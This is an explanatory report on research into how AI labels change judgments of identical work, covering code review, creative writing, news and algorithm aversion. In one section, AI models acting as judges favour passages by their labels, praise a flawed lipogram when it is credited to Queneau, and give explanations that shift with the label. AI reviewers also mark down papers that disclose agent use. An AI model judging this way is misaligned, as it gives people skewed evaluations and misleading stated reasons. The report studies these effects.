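# Bias in how people judge AI-written and human-written work

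## The claim and how it can be tested

People judge a work partly by who they think made it. Researchers have begun to test whether telling people that AI made a work changes how they judge it, and in which direction, when the work itself stays the same. Their experiments cover poetry, journalism, painting, music and computer code. An AI label here means any statement to the evaluator that AI made or helped make a work, whether or not the statement is true.

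Some users and critics of AI claim that people praise flawed output from a model when they would reject the same output from a colleague. Suppose a developer asks a model for code that retries a payment when the bank's server does not answer. The code has clear names and passes its tests, but it sends the payment again without checking whether the first attempt went through, so some customers will pay twice. The developer notices this while trying the code out, replies that it is great work with one small thing to fix, and asks for another version. According to the claim, the developer would have sent the same code back to a colleague with a sharp comment.

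Developers send work back during code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it joins the shared code base. On GitHub, a platform for hosting code, authors usually submit a change for review as a pull request, which Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, describe as a combination of the changed lines (the "diff"), a discussion and a merge button. At Google, according to the company's own published account, the author uploads a change and revises it in response to reviewers' comments until a reviewer marks it "looks good to me." The author can also be a coding agent, an AI system that edits code and opens pull requests with limited human direction. Treude and Baltes cite GitHub's count that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Agents also review code, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI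 Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, study changes for which both the author and the reviewer are AI agents.

Pavel Samsonov, who writes on user experience and product management, stated the claim in February 2026 in the newsletter Product Picnic: "We are extending unearned grace to LLMs" (large language models). Samsonov argues that a colleague as unreliable as an LLM would lose their job, and that the same people who lose patience with a delivery team for needing an explanation will endlessly rewrite their prompts to a chatbot. The essay contains no measurements. Samsonov wants to persuade readers to show their coworkers some of that patience, and lists a few possible causes but says the cause does not matter.

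Edy Silva, a developer, reports the reverse in *The Double Standard Is Killing AI Adoption in Your Team*, a post on the blog of the software consultancy Codeminer42. Silva writes that developers go over an agent's code "with a magnifying glass" and dismiss it for a variable name they dislike, then approve a colleague's pull request that has no tests and takes three readings to follow. Silva asks for one standard for both. In *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, Miessler (2025) similarly complains that critics fault models for giving varying answers, although a hundred security experts would also differ widely over how to carry out one assessment.

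Samsonov complains that people let bad work through, while Silva complains that reviewers reject adequate work. Both write from experience, and each may be right about the people they have watched.

### Label, work and role

Neither account isolates the effect of knowing that AI made something. The developer who praises the model and rebukes the colleague is usually looking at different code in each case, and has a different role.

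An unbiased reviewer will still treat generated code and colleagues' code differently if the two have different faults. LeadDev reported on a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which the maintainers of software projects would have rejected at least half of the generated changes that had passed automated tests. Prejudice might explain some of those rejections, but so might faults that the tests do not catch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations from real projects, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could come from stricter reviewers, worse code, or agents that respond badly to comments.

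The evaluator's role also matters. The developer in the example asked for the payment code and wants it to work. In its account of code review, Google values the reviewer as someone who can give feedback "unbiased by an author's perspective." The Software Sustainability Institute's *4.5 Reviewing a Pull Request* explains that GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. A person who prompts a model is neither the author nor an independent reviewer, because they chose the task and worded the request but did not write the code. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that writing code forces a programmer to understand it in a way that accepting a generated change does not. Some of what looks like bias in favor of AI may therefore be bias in favor of the evaluator's own project.

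Work can be written by AI or by a person, labeled as either, and judged by someone who did or did not request it, which makes eight possible situations. In everyday life, people mostly compare correctly labeled AI work that they requested with correctly labeled work by a colleague that they did not request. These two situations differ in all three factors, so comparing them cannot show what caused the difference in judgment.

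The label effect is the part that the label alone causes. For a given work w, with the evaluator's role held constant, it is

L(w) = mean rating of w under an AI label − mean rating of w under a human label

Suppose fifty reviewers who believe a model wrote the payment code give it an average of 6.5 out of 10, and fifty who believe a colleague wrote it give it an average of 5.0. Then L(w) is +1.5. A negative value is an AI penalty. The claim predicts a positive value for flawed work. This report calls that leniency, meaning that people accept or praise flawed work more readily than the same work from another source. It also helps to measure L(w) for a sound version of the code. If the sound version also gains 1.5 points, the reviewers favor AI work in general. If it gains nothing, they are forgiving the fault in particular.

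The human label also needs to be chosen carefully. Treude and Baltes mention earlier research in which the people who merge changes based their trust in a change on the contributor's reputation. Comparing an agent with an anonymous stranger could therefore give a different result from comparing it with a respected teammate, and the claim is about colleagues.

### Blind, truthful and swapped labels

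People can't judge the same work twice without the first reading affecting the second, so experimenters usually divide evaluators into groups at random and vary what each group believes about the source. For example, in *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in ninety-nine styles, and had the language model GPT-4 write its own version of each. Their 556 human participants saw the passages in pairs and chose the one that better matched the intended style.

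In the blind condition, the passages were labeled only A and B, and nothing in the instructions or on the screen mentioned AI. A second group saw truthful labels, and a third saw swapped labels, with Queneau's passage attributed to GPT-4 and GPT-4's to Queneau. Each participant was in only one condition, because anyone who saw several might have guessed the purpose of the study.

In blind evaluation, people judge works without knowing who or what made them, which shows how the works compare without labels. Truthful labels are closer to how people usually encounter works, but they mix the effect of the label with that of the content. If readers prefer Queneau's passage when it is correctly labeled, they may like the label or the passage. Swapping the labels separates the two, because the text stays the same while its supposed author changes. Haverals and Martin therefore took the share of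 choices that went to GPT-4's passages under swapped labels and subtracted the share under truthful labels. A positive result means a preference for whatever carries the human label, which is the opposite of the sign convention for L(w) above.

When readers choose between a work labeled as AI-written and one labeled as human-written, a shift in their choices could mean that they marked the first down or marked the second up. Showing one work at a time, and including a group that sees no label, partly separates these effects, though people in that group may still guess who or what wrote the work.

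The claim about code can be tested with the same method plus a seeded fault, which is a known error that researchers deliberately place in the work to measure whether reviewers find it. Researchers would tell half the reviewers that an agent wrote the double-charging payment code and the other half that a colleague wrote it. The method depends on reviewers believing what they are told about who wrote the code, so it is worth asking them afterward whether they did.

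### Ratings, approvals and corrections

Reviewers' decisions matter as much as their opinions. Unlike most ratings, an approval has consequences, and it depends on the reviewer's threshold as well as on how good the work seems. If a reviewer approves every code change rated above 6, a label that lowers a rating from 8.0 to 7.5 has no effect on what enters the code base, while one that lowers a rating from 6.2 to 5.7 keeps the change out. An experiment can therefore find a clear label effect on ratings and none on approvals.

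A reviewer can find problems with a change, leave critical remarks on it, and still approve it. Google encourages its engineers to approve changes that improve the code base rather than wait for a better solution. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions a reviewer can make: comment, approve, or request changes.

Correction requires more of the reviewer, who has to find the fault and then get it repaired. This is hard to compare between people and models, because a reviewer typically leaves a comment for a colleague to act on, while the user of a model may type another prompt or fix the line by hand, leaving no criticism for a researcher to count. Treude and Baltes raise a related problem for studies of project records. Some developers now review changes inside their conversations with an agent, and the pull request, if there is one, shows no trace of that review. A lack of recorded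 criticism is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are lenient.

The developer in the opening example praised the code, noticed the fault and had it fixed. The developer may well have been lenient in rating the code, but was not lenient in correcting it. Praising the code and merging it unchanged would have been a false acceptance, which means approving work that contains a fault the reviewer was supposed to catch.

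### Lower standards or poorer detection

False acceptances can rise because reviewers demand less of a change before approving it, or because they have become worse at telling good changes from bad ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI output for inaccuracy and unfairness.

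The theory treats each change as leaving the reviewer with an impression of soundness, stronger for some changes than for others. Sound changes make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer approves whatever exceeds some threshold, the criterion. Let H be the share of sound changes that the reviewer approves and F the share of faulty ones, which is the false acceptance rate. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

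d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impression made by sound changes and the average impression made by faulty ones. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the reviewer leans toward approval.

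In a hypothetical example, a reviewer sees 100 sound and 100 faulty changes under each label. Under the human label, the reviewer approves 80 of the sound changes and 30 of the faulty ones. Then z(H) is 0.842 and z(F) is −0.524, which gives a d′ of about 1.37 and a c of about −0.16. The table shows these values alongside two invented results for the AI label.

| Label | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved | d′ | c |
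|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| AI, lower standard | 88% | 42% | 1.38 | −0.49 |
| AI, poorer detection | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 |

False acceptances go from 30% to 42% in both AI rows. At 88% and 42%, though, the reviewer tells sound from faulty as well as before and simply asks for less. At 80% and 42% the reviewer passes no more sound work than before, only more faulty work, because the faults have become harder to distinguish. (The criterion moves in that row as well, but the reviewer need not have relaxed at all. Faulty changes now look more like sound ones, which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured.)

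An experiment that showed reviewers only faulty code would record the same rise from 30% to 42% whether they had lowered their standard or lost skill. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls testing items of just one kind a surprisingly common mistake. Measuring the share of correct decisions does not solve the problem, because that share falls from 75% to 73% when reviewers only lower their standard. The fall looks like a small loss of skill, even though d′ does not change.

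The distinction affects which remedy will work. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had become less able to see the faults. A code reviewer with a lenient criterion might need only an instruction to be stricter. A reviewer who cannot see the fault needs better tests or more time, and stricter instructions would mostly make that person reject more good work.

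A lenient criterion is not always a mistake, either. If one change in ten is faulty, the lenient reviewer in the table approves 12 more faulty changes per 1,000 than under the human label, and wrongly rejects 72 fewer sound ones. That trade-off is bad for payment code but may be good for the wording of a help page. The claim is that the criterion moves with the label when the work and the stakes are the same. Samsonov's version predicts a lower c under the AI label, and Silva's predicts a higher one.

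According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of the criterion only if reviewers' impressions of sound and faulty work follow normal curves with equal spread. Testing this requires more than approve-or-reject decisions, such as confidence ratings on a scale of several steps. Small samples can also cause problems, and a reviewer may see only a handful of changes because code takes so long to read. For example, someone who approves all ten sound changes has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual fix is to subtract half an approval and use 95% instead.

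## How an AI label changes ratings of writing

Most label experiments so far have used writing rather than code, and most of their results go against the claim that people are lenient toward AI. Readers usually judge a text more harshly if they believe a model wrote it, even when every word is the same. This AI penalty can be large when readers have to choose between two similar texts, but it is usually small when they rate one text at a time. In some experiments, the label lowers readers' opinion of the author but not of the text.

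### Choosing between two texts

In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the readers who saw no labels slightly preferred GPT-4's passages to Queneau's. They picked GPT-4's version as the better match for the intended style 55.3% of the time. Truthful labels lowered that share to 47.8%. Swapped labels raised it to 61.5%. The bias toward the human label is therefore

61.5% − 47.8% = 13.7 percentage points

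Readers who saw labels decided in about 90 seconds, compared with 116 for those who didn't, so some may have used the label as a shortcut.

Part of the 13.7 points may be respect for Queneau in particular, a celebrated author. One label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" and the other "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)." Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with "AI-authored" against "Human-authored," and again with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human." The bias stayed about the same size both times, but they used only AI models as judges in these repeats and did not test the neutral wording on people.

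In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed people plain labels, "Human Generated" and "AI Generated," and saw a larger shift. They had three language models rephrase Wikipedia introductions, summarize news articles and argue for a position on a controversial topic. Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared each result with a text by a human author, making 16,200 judgments. Raters who saw no labels also guessed which text was the human one. They were wrong half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, and 43% of the time for summaries.

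Truthful labels raised the share of raters who preferred the human text by about 15 or 16 percentage points in every task. Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the human label as "over 30%" because they measure the rise relative to the blind score. For rephrasing, the share rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, an increase of about a third. Subtracting one labeled condition from the other, as Haverals and Martin do, gives a difference of 32 to 37 percentage points. The table shows how often the AI text was chosen in both studies, including by the 13 AI models that Haverals and Martin also tested as judges.

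| Judges and task | Blind | Truthful labels | Swapped labels | Shift toward the human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin, people, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Haverals and Martin, AI models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, people, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, people, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
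| Zhu and colleagues, people, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

Readers evidently prefer the human text even without a famous name on the label. The bigger shift on Mechanical Turk may have more to do with the material and the raters. A paragraph and its paraphrase differ so little that a label can easily sway raters' choice between them, and raters who earn 42 to 60 cents a task have little incentive to look for a better reason to choose.

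Choices can also make a slight preference look like a strong one. Someone who finds two passages almost equally good but leans toward the human one because of its label makes the same choice as someone who finds the AI passage dreadful.

### Rating one text at a time

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Typically, each participant read a poem or story by ChatGPT. Some were told that AI had written it, and others that a person had. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%. A story that would have scored 5.0 would get about 4.7.

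The three researchers then tried to remove the penalty. They compared poetry with prose and first-person with third-person narration, and they swapped human characters for animals, aliens and robots. They also had people read about the impressive abilities of AI beforehand. Some of these changes seemed to matter, but the effects did not replicate. Stories about aliens drew a smaller penalty in one experiment but not in the next. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment but not in two follow-up experiments.

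Two of the failed attempts are relevant to code review. In one, some participants judged the writing as art and others judged its objective quality and coherence, which is closer to what a code reviewer does. The AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount in both groups. In the other, participants read prize-winning stories. An AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points, and a label that credited a person working with AI lowered it by 0.390. Weak AI prose cannot explain these drops, because humans wrote the stories.

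Raj and colleagues think readers mark down AI-labeled work because it seems less authentic. In every experiment that measured authenticity, the penalty disappeared statistically once they took that measure into account. But they did not vary authenticity independently of the label, so readers who liked a story less for some other reason might also have called it less authentic.

A lower rating does not always change what people do. In an experiment with real incentives, Abel, of Bowdoin College, gave 654 people a short story labeled as human-written or AI-written and asked how much they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story but did not change how long they read or how much money or work they would give to read the ending, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

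### Dislike of AI or favor toward people

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, tested whether readers mark AI down or mark human authors up. They asked 1,203 people to rate short advertisements and campaign messages, such as an appeal to wash hands more often. Professional writers at a large consulting firm wrote some of the texts, ChatGPT-4 wrote others, and the rest combined the work of both. One group of raters heard nothing about the sources, another knew the true source of every text, and nobody received a false label.

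Without labels, people were more satisfied with ChatGPT-4's texts than with the professionals' (5.29 against 4.93 on a seven-point scale). Naming the human source raised satisfaction with the professionals' texts by 0.09 points and made people willing to pay roughly 20% more for them. Naming ChatGPT-4 lowered satisfaction with its texts by 0.05 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favor humans but are not averse to AI.

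The evidence for human favoritism is stronger than the evidence against AI aversion. The estimate for the AI label is so imprecise that a penalty of 0.09 points, as large as the human bonus, would also fit the data. The human label also carried prestige, because participants had read that the writers came from one of the world's best consulting firms. Zhang and Gosline doubt that this mattered, because a third group read the same description without learning which texts the professionals wrote, and did not give higher ratings. However, the description may raise ratings only when readers know which texts the professionals wrote.

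An AI label can also lower judgments when there is no human label to compare it with. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy but had no detectable effect on support for it.

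This experiment used an unusually good sample, drawn at random from British addresses, so the penalty is not limited to people who take online surveys for money. It is still an uncertain test of dislike for AI, because the page imitated the BBC News website and readers who saw no note may have assumed that a BBC journalist wrote the article. Lowering an estimate of accuracy is also easier to defend than lowering a rating for style. Readers can tell whether they like a poem by reading it, but they usually can't check a news report that way, so its source is legitimate evidence of its accuracy.

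Familiarity with generative AI may reduce the penalty. Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a brief explanation of generative AI before the article, and in that group the note lowered ratings by about 0.16 points less. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when more than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were not sure whether they had. The same note might lower ratings less today.

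In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) mention a study in which machine learning experts read three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one written by a language model, and one edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three versions higher than those who had to guess, and they chose the model-edited version most often. Developers who use AI every day may resemble these experts more than they resemble the general public.

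### Judging the author

People can also think less of an author for using AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in all of them people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students in these experiments trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using AI 20% less. Gentler wording did not prevent the drop, even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

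Losing trust in a person differs from thinking less of a text. A reader who has the whole story learns nothing more about its sentences from the author's name. But a student who hears that a professor grades with AI does learn something about the professor, who may be putting in less effort or handing over a duty that students expect a teacher to perform. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* attributes the loss of trust to this kind of departure from the norm that a human does the work. The students may judge the professor too harshly, but they are not rating identical work differently.

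Some experiments asked people to judge both the work and its creator. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 participants read news, travel descriptions, health articles or jokes. People had written all of the texts, but they were labeled as the work of a person, a person with AI assistance, or an AI. When the label mentioned AI, participants were less satisfied, thought the creator was less qualified and assumed the creator had made less effort. Their ratings of the text's originality, trustworthiness and presentation did not change. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* also reports no reliable difference between ratings of work by a person with an AI and work by two people, although the person who had worked with the AI got a worse reputation.

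These results conflict with those of Raj and colleagues, whose participants rated the text itself lower. The penalty for the author seems more dependable than the penalty for the text. But it may have little bearing on the claim about leniency, because a developer working alone with a model has no human author to think less of. Schilke and Reimann, quoted in Glessmer (2025), write that people trust someone who discloses AI use "even less than an autonomous AI agent performing the same task." A reviewer could therefore be harder on a colleague who submits generated code than on an agent that submits the same code under its own name.

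### Human and AI work side by side

Readers may distrust AI text more when they know they are reading a mix of AI-written and human-written work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes earlier research by Jakesch and colleagues, who found a penalty in such mixed settings and called it the Replicant Effect.

Whether participants could compare labels could explain some of the disagreement between the experiments. Haverals and Martin put a human label and an AI label side by side and found clear shifts in ratings, as did Zhu and colleagues. In Zhang and Gosline's study, each participant read texts from only one kind of source, and the AI label made no significant difference. Two studies don't fit this pattern. Participants in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* saw all three labels and still did not rate the text lower, while participants in the experiments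 by Raj and colleagues gave lower ratings even though they read only one piece.

If mixing matters, the penalty should be stronger in a review queue with pull requests from both agents and colleagues than in a long session with one model. Samsonov complains mainly about people who keep rewriting their prompts to a chatbot, which is closer to the long session. Nobody in these experiments worked with a model over several rounds.

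Outside experiments, readers often have to decide for themselves whether to label a work as AI-written, and they may do so because they already dislike it. Dibia analyzed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that in 4.4% of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. These reviewers complained more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviewers did. Some had concrete evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses in the text. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing. Those reviewers may have disliked the book before they applied the label, so a survey of people's opinions about work they believe to be AI-made cannot replace an experiment with assigned labels.

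### AI models as judges

Labels also affect the judgments of language models, which now grade essays, screen job applications and review code. The 13 models that Haverals and Martin tested had almost no preference in blind evaluation, but their choices shifted by 34.3 points toward passages labeled as human-written. That shift was about two and a half times the shift among human readers, and every model was more biased than those readers. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by Queneau and by each other, and the shift was 25.8 points.

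The models also explained their choices, and the explanations changed with the labels. In English translation, one of Queneau's exercises tells the story in Cockney dialect with heavy phonetic spelling. One model praised its "deep commitment" to the accent when the labels were truthful, while another called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as GPT-4's. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may not give the real reasons. Across 5,846 pairs of judgments in which only the labels differed, the model picked a different passage 32.5% of the time. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn to defer to people because developers train them on human preferences, but their experiments do not test that explanation.

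In a test of scientific reviewing, the penalty depended on how much of the work was credited to AI. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and changed only the section in which the authors state how they used AI. Six AI reviewers rated the versions. Saying that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments. When the statement credited AI with everything, all six gave significantly lower ratings, with drops ranging from 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale.

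Even a small penalty could keep a paper out of a conference. When asked for a rating without a written review, Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the six reviewers, lowered its rating by 0.19 points for the agent statement. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based only on that model's ratings. An accepted paper was 18 percentage points more likely to be rejected if the model rated it again with the statement added than if it rated the same paper again without it.

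### A text with a definite error

Most of these experiments measure taste or trust, and hardly any include an indisputable mistake. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, quotes Raj as saying that the 16 experiments do not address the quality of AI writing, since they varied only the label on the same text. Readers who enjoy a story less under an AI label might still let a factual error in it pass, and might do so more readily if they expect less of a model than of a person. Average ratings of a story without errors cannot show whether they would.

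Peer review offers some indirect evidence. Leysen and colleagues cite a study of real reviews in which human reviewers rated weak papers lower when the papers contained text that a detector attributed to a language model, but did not rate strong papers lower for it. The reviewers seem to have been harsher on AI text in weak papers, not more lenient. But the researchers did not assign the AI text at random, and the weak papers that contained it may have had other problems. Leysen and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating of a scientific paper.

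One of Queneau's exercises, the lipogram, has to avoid the letter "e" entirely. Queneau's version, in Barbara Wright's translation, does so, but GPT-4's uses the letter nine times. The AI models were more lenient toward this error when the passage was attributed to Queneau. They chose the faulty passage in 11 of 38 trials under truthful labels and in 23 of 36 when it carried his name. One model even praised it for leaving out the "e."

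People did the reverse. Twelve of the 31 readers who knew the faulty passage was GPT-4's chose it, compared with six of the 33 who thought it was Queneau's. The claim about leniency predicts a difference in this direction. But Haverals and Martin read the result as a sign that people held to the rule whatever the label, and most readers in both groups did choose the correct passage. The groups are very small, and with thirty exercises in the experiment, chance could easily produce one gap of this size. The readers gave no reasons for their choices, so nobody knows whether those twelve people overlooked the nine e's or saw them and did not mind.

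## Reactions to mistakes that people notice

Readers who approve a text containing an error may have missed the error. When people know that a machine has made a mistake, they often lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person, but they also tend to be less angry. Both reactions could affect how a developer responds to bad code from a model, though neither is the same as praising the code.

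### How much error people say they would accept

An AI system for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified the first patient it assessed in clinical use at a Copenhagen hospital, and the team that had installed it was surprised by how skeptical its own members became. The team then ran an anonymous phone poll at a morning conference of the radiology department, asking how often human readers may make mistakes on knee osteoarthritis, and then how often AI may. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

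In earlier tests, human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of knee X-rays, and this AI system had an error rate of 13%. The staff's error limit for people was therefore close to people's actual rate, while their limit for AI was about half the system's actual rate.

The poll is weak evidence, though. It covered one department, including secretaries and administrators, and everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced the second answer. The team also excluded as an outlier one person who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. With that person included, the averages would be about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and the difference would probably not be statistically significant.

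Patients gave a similar answer at a Swedish hospital where AI was reading mammograms alongside radiologists. Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women there for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. They reasoned that humans make mistakes, but most of them expected medical technology to make none. Two women had a more practical reason for the stricter standard, one that is not a prejudice. A flaw in the software could affect a great many patients, whereas a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm.

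A survey of people with an interest in eye disease seems to show the opposite. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026) asked readers of a charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of deciding whether a patient needs more treatment. The options differed in error rate, how long the result took, whether a human or an AI read the scan first, and whether anyone checked the reading. Among the 181 people who finished the task, the error rate accounted for 34.4% of the weight in the rankings, and whether anyone checked the reading accounted for 33.6%. Whether a human or an AI read the scan first accounted for only 10.9%, and on average people had almost no preference between the two.

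This does not contradict the Copenhagen poll. The method assumes that each feature counts separately, so it cannot show whether a 10% error rate bothers patients more when the errors come from AI. Also, more than half of the people who started the survey did not finish it.

### Losing confidence after seeing errors

People may not act on the limits they give in a survey. Researchers who study algorithm aversion look at what people do after watching a machine make mistakes. Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm even when it does better than a person, especially after seeing it make a mistake.

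*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on reactions to mistakes. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used information from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results. Another group made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast that was close enough.

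People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and almost twice as large in another task, which was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In three of the four experiments with this comparison, the difference was clear even for participants who had seen the model beat the human forecaster. The effect was not always large. Among participants in the biggest experiment who thought the model more likely than themselves to get a forecast exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

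Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. For each forecaster, the table compares the ratings of people who had seen neither forecaster with those of people who had seen only that one.

| Task and human forecaster | Model, not seen | Model, seen | Human, not seen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, participant's own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
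| Airline passengers, own forecasts | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Confidence in the model usually fell further than confidence in the human, although the model's errors were smaller. The last row comes closest to comparing a model with a colleague, because the human forecaster in that experiment was someone other than the participant. That was also the only experiment in which confidence in the human fell significantly. In the other experiments, people may have been more patient with the human partly because they were judging themselves.

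These participants could not change the model's forecasts. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Developers can reword a prompt or edit the generated code as much as they like, so an error may put them off less than it did the participants who could not change the forecasts.

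### Expecting machines to be perfect

One explanation for algorithm aversion is that people expect machines to be perfect and are therefore more disappointed when machines make mistakes. In the airline task, participants who had seen no forecasts greatly overestimated the model. They expected it to get 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, but its actual rate was about 6 in 50.

But they also overestimated themselves. They expected to get 16.7 states right, while people actually got about 2 in 50. Seeing the model's results lowered their estimate for the model to 15.2, and seeing their own results lowered their estimate for themselves to 8.4. Both estimates fell by about half, but only confidence in the model dropped significantly. Disappointment alone can't explain this difference, although the estimate for the model fell more in absolute terms.

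Dietvorst and colleagues found no support for the idea that people choose the human because they want a perfect forecast and think only a human might produce one. Every group they asked, including those who mostly bet on themselves, thought the model was more likely to be exactly right.

A better explanation may be that people draw different conclusions from the same error. Participants rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. People may therefore see a human error as a lapse that won't be repeated, but a machine's error as a defect that will persist. That inference is often fair. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that US regulators usually approve medical AI in a "locked" form, which gives the same answer for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one.

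The inference that a mistake will be repeated is weaker for a language model, because the model may answer the same question differently the next time and can use a correction later in the same conversation. People who expect little of AI also have less confidence to lose.

### Errors by language models

In an experiment with GPT-5, people held bad advice against the model more than against human advisers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them by text message with an adviser. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. After each conversation, participants learned the correct answer. Some advisers argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, and others in only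 two. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

Participants who had received only good advice from GPT-5 gave in to it 90% of the time in that last conversation, compared with 55% for those who had received a mix of good and bad advice. With human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Bad advice therefore lowered the rate by 35 percentage points for GPT-5 but only 6 for human advisers.

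This looks like algorithm aversion, but there are other explanations. Human advisers often explained even correct answers badly, so people may have trusted them too little for mistakes to lower that trust much. People who had seen GPT-5 argue for wrong answers still followed it at least as often as people followed a human with the same record. The study also didn't test the effect of labels, because the researchers called every adviser "an advisor." Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI, but about half of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI.

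People also had to notice the errors for them to have an effect. In an earlier experiment, participants never learned the correct answers. A model that had been wrong in all of the first four conversations then persuaded them 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had always been right.

Two large reviews suggest that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and otherwise preferred humans by 0.50. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations among 76,142 consumers, but they say this aversion is changing quickly and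 is often an artifact of how researchers study it. These averages measure general preferences, so they don't show whether a mistake lowers people's opinion of an AI more than their opinion of a person.

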